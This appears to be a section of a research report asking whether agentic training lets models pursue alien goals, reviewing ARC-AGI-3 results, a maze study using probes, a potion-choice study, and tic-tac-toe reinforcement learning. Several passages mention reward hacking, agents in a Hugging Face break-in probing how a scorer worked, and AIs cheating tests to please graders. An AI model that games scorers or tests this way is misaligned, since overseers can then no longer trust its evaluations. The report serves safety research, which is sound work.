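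## Whether agentic training has narrowed the gap

The reasoning models in the last section were given the rules, and most of their tasks were short. An agent may have to work out what counts as success and then pursue it for hundreds of steps. Developers prepare models for this through *agentic training*, which is reinforcement learning on long tasks where the model uses tools and gets a score for the outcome. Models have improved greatly at such tasks in 2026, but it is much harder to tell whether they have also become better at pursuing alien goals.

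### Games without instructions

The largest improvement is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple, abstract games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players aren't told the goal. They have to infer it by trying things and watching what changes, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score in the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

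The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on 3 September. The scores depend on how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so they aren't the percentage of games won. Even so, they have risen a great deal in under six months.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score is from the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models because it treats every company's models alike. The higher score is from the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

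The 99.9% figure is a poor basis for comparing Astra with other models, but it is evidence about weak pursuit. The same model did far better with different software around it, so it must already have had most of the skill it needed. It may have lacked a good way to keep track of what it had learned. That would fit the goal-drift experiments, in which agents drifted less when researchers erased their history. If that was the problem, better software could make an agent much more competent at a long task without further training.

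But the designers chose goals that people can find, which limits what the test can show about alien goals. A goal that people reliably discover by playing can't be very alien, and wanting to win a game is a very human goal. A player also finds out when it has won, whereas an agent trying to make the number of open windows in Lisbon equal the number of unread letters in Oslo would have to count both to know whether it had succeeded. The designers could include goals that people usually fail to guess, but then they would lose the human scores they need to judge how hard each game is.

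### A key that opens nothing

An agent that fails on ARC-AGI-3 may have misunderstood its surroundings, or it may not have pursued its goal very hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate these explanations by comparing an agent's moves with the maps and plans that researchers can read inside it. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It sees a maze as text and moves one square at a time towards a marked goal.

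The agent made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a particular layout.

The researchers then added a locked door, and the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another set of mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

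The researchers suggest that the agent associates keys with progress because keys matter in many games. If they are right, a habit learned from human text was competing with the goal in the prompt. An agent with an alien goal might face this kind of distraction all the time, because the world is full of things that people usually want. But the effect was small. In the mazes with a useless key and no door, 97% of the agent's moves were still the best available, and some of the other 3% would have gone towards the key by chance.

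The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the agent's picture of the maze, labelling roughly 70 to 75% of squares correctly and usually placing the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves in the real maze would have been the best move on this reconstructed map. Many of its mistakes therefore looked like sensible attempts to reach a goal it had located incorrectly.

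That helps distinguish inability from weak pursuit, but some of the 58% is due to chance. The agent has only four moves, so a move that is wrong on one map will sometimes be right on another. The researchers also couldn't redirect the agent by altering its activity at a single layer of the network, so the map they read may not be the one it uses to choose its moves.

They were less successful at reading the agent's plans. A probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time after it had reasoned, up from 42% before. But the best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning also made the maze harder to read from the agent's internal activity, perhaps because the agent was by then focused on its next move. An auditor looking for a strange goal by reading an agent's plans this way would see only a step or two ahead.

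The agent did badly in mazes where fog hid each square until the agent came within three squares of it. It ran into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it already knew about. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. It concentrated on where it was and ignored what it had already tried. The researchers describe these failures without giving scores, and suggest that training on mathematics and code hadn't prepared the models for mazes.

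In Menon and colleagues' drift tests, GPT-5.1 always returned to its investment goal after inheriting another agent's mistakes. So a model that is good at keeping a goal can still be bad at reaching one. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score suggests that newer models explore much better, since playing those games efficiently requires remembering past attempts.

### What models choose to work on

In those tests, the designers set the goal. Molinaro and colleagues instead let models choose their own goals in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, which has two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes contain parts of others, so learning one can help with another. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns to work on whatever it likes, then takes a surprise test on every potion. The researchers ran each model 50 times and compared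 the results with those of 175 people.

| Player | Picked the same potion again | Correct recipes when choosing freely | Correct recipes in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Its results looked excellent until it was tested on the other five potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually hadn't found the recipe. Even Centaur, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments, chose differently from people.

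GPT-5's behaviour doesn't seem to be due to its reasoning effort, which was set to the minimum. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to think through each choice step by step, it repeated itself even more (98% of the time), and its test score rose only to 32%. They also had the newer GPT-5.4 play the original version on a website, as the people had, and reached the same conclusions.

The study is mainly about which goals a model picks. People worked on all six potions even though nobody paid them to learn the recipes. Most of the models had surely been trained on a great deal of writing about curiosity, but they showed little of it. Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking. Training that rewards one success after another could well produce this behaviour, though the study doesn't test the cause. The behaviour isn't especially alien, since people also keep pursuing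 easy successes. Because the models could choose only among six potions, none could pick a truly strange goal.

One variation does concern competence. It replaced the names of the potions, the ingredients and everything else important in the game with made-up words such as "blickets". Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 98% on the surprise test, so it could learn to achieve a goal whose name meant nothing. But only the names had become alien. The task was still to put things in the right order, and the game still signalled success.

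### What practice at one game teaches

All of these tests used finished models, so they can't separate the effects of agentic training from those of everything else that went into the models. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) followed three small models through reinforcement learning on a single game, tic-tac-toe. Training rewarded legal moves, best moves and correctly formatted answers.

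The strongest of the three models had 1.5 billion parameters. It chose the best move in 8% of positions before training and 76% afterwards. Much of that rise came from learning to make legal moves, which it had managed only 12% of the time before training, so the rise overstates how much its play improved. In positions with at least five legal moves, the trained model found a best move 64% of the time, while picking legal moves at random would find one 39% of the time.

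The text the model was trained on almost certainly covered tic-tac-toe, whose perfect strategy appears in many books and web pages. It still didn't play competently until it was also trained on a few thousand scored positions. That supports the view that reward builds skill, at least for a model this small.

The new skill carried over in some ways. The model did nearly as well on positions it hadn't trained on (77%) as on those it had (79%), so it hadn't just memorised the answers. It could also play whole games, though it had practised only single moves. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games by giving illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained one forfeited none of its 154. The trained version drew all 16 games against a lightweight frontier model but lost 84 to stronger ones.

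When Nagar and Tan drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 50%. The model also often failed to treat a rotated or reflected board as the same position, choosing the matching move only about 57% of the time.

Nagar and Tan looked for the cause inside the network. Before training, a probe could partly detect whether a player had to block or could force a win, and it did no better after training. Training mostly made facts available directly from the prompt more prominent, such as how far the game had progressed. They conclude that the model learned to use those facts more, rather than developing new concepts of strategy.

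They didn't test whether the skill would transfer to another game, or to trying to lose at tic-tac-toe. A model this small probably wouldn't do either very well, given its trouble with redrawn boards. Frontier models differ because they train on a huge variety of tasks. Some habits, such as checking progress and trying another route after a failure, help with almost any goal. A model that has practised them on thousands of objectives may be able to use them for a new one.

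### Could agency outgrow the personas?

If models gain enough skill from agentic training itself, the persona account could stop describing them well. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues thought that much larger post-training or very unfamiliar kinds of work might cause this, though they had not seen the account weaken during 2025.

They think the account could remain as useful as it has been or become much less useful. No outcome could prove that forecast wrong, but they also offer a good test of the account. If it is complete, someone who fully understood the Assistant's character would never be surprised by what the AI did.

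The evidence since then is mixed. The agent drawn to useless keys seems to have kept associations from human text, despite OpenAI's post-training. The tic-tac-toe models mostly used existing information in new ways, as we would expect from the persona account, but they were tiny. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 isn't much evidence either way, because people can play those games, so a human-like character could too.

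GPT-5's potion brewing fits the account less well. Marks and colleagues point out that a model trying to play a human-like character may make inhuman mistakes because it lacks the skill, but picking a different potion takes no skill. A defender could say that GPT-5 was playing someone who cares only about getting answers right. That would explain the result, but only after the fact.

The agents in the Hugging Face break-in may be a better example of a surprise. Few people would have predicted from a helpful assistant's character that it would be so interested in how a scorer worked, though a human hacker might well be. The forecast therefore remains open, and the persona account seems most likely to fail first on behaviour that reward encourages.

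Marks and colleagues ran a check that would be easy to repeat as agentic training grows. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued the text as if the request were a line in a computer file. Apart from a few exceptions, such as the coin that favoured the task Claude liked, they saw no sign of goals outside conversations. If later models consistently pursued a goal in text like this, that would be a reason to suspect agency that doesn't depend on the Assistant.

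### Three ways for the gap to shrink

If next year's models did much better than this year's at some strange goal, their scores alone wouldn't show why. The models may have become better planners, which would help with any goal. They may have practised that goal or one very like it. Or people may have started writing about the goal, as they did with paperclips, so that it is no longer alien.

Researchers could tell them apart by testing an older and a newer model on goals with different histories. The scores below are made up, and the three goals are equally difficult.

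| Goal | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written about it or trained the model on it | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| People have recently written about it | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Developers have trained the newer model on it, but nobody has written about it | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Better general planning accounts for the 15 points in the first row. The second goal gained ten more from familiarity, and the third gained 25 more from practice. This assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. The researchers would also need to test a familiar goal, because better planning would raise that score too. If that goal also gained 15 points, better planning would have made the model more dangerous without narrowing the gap.

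The explanations matter because each undermines the protection differently. Better planning makes a model more competent at every alien goal, including those nobody has thought of. Practice helps only with objectives that training has rewarded, or similar ones, but those may be the misaligned goals a model is most likely to acquire. Familiarity reduces the number of alien goals but doesn't make the model any better at the ones that remain.

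Better planning probably explains much of Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation doesn't publish the games behind these scores, so Astra is unlikely to have practised or read about them. It could still have practised on similar games, and the scores don't show how much that helped. Its nearly perfect play in newly generated betting games also suggests better planning, though its aim in both cases was to win. Practice is clearly the main explanation for the tic-tac-toe results, because the researchers started with a fixed model and trained it only on that game.

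Familiarity may matter most for score-seeking. Before language models, hardly anyone had written about an AI that cheats on its tests to please a grader. People now publish incident reports, essays and experiments about this behavior, and later models will train on some of them. A future model could learn from these texts that AIs typically seek high scores, and learn in detail how they have done it.

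Publishing a list of alien goals could also make the gap harder to measure, because later models may be trained on the list and on people's suggestions for achieving those goals. Researchers would have to keep some goals secret and replace any that leaked, or their test would gradually become a test of familiar goals.
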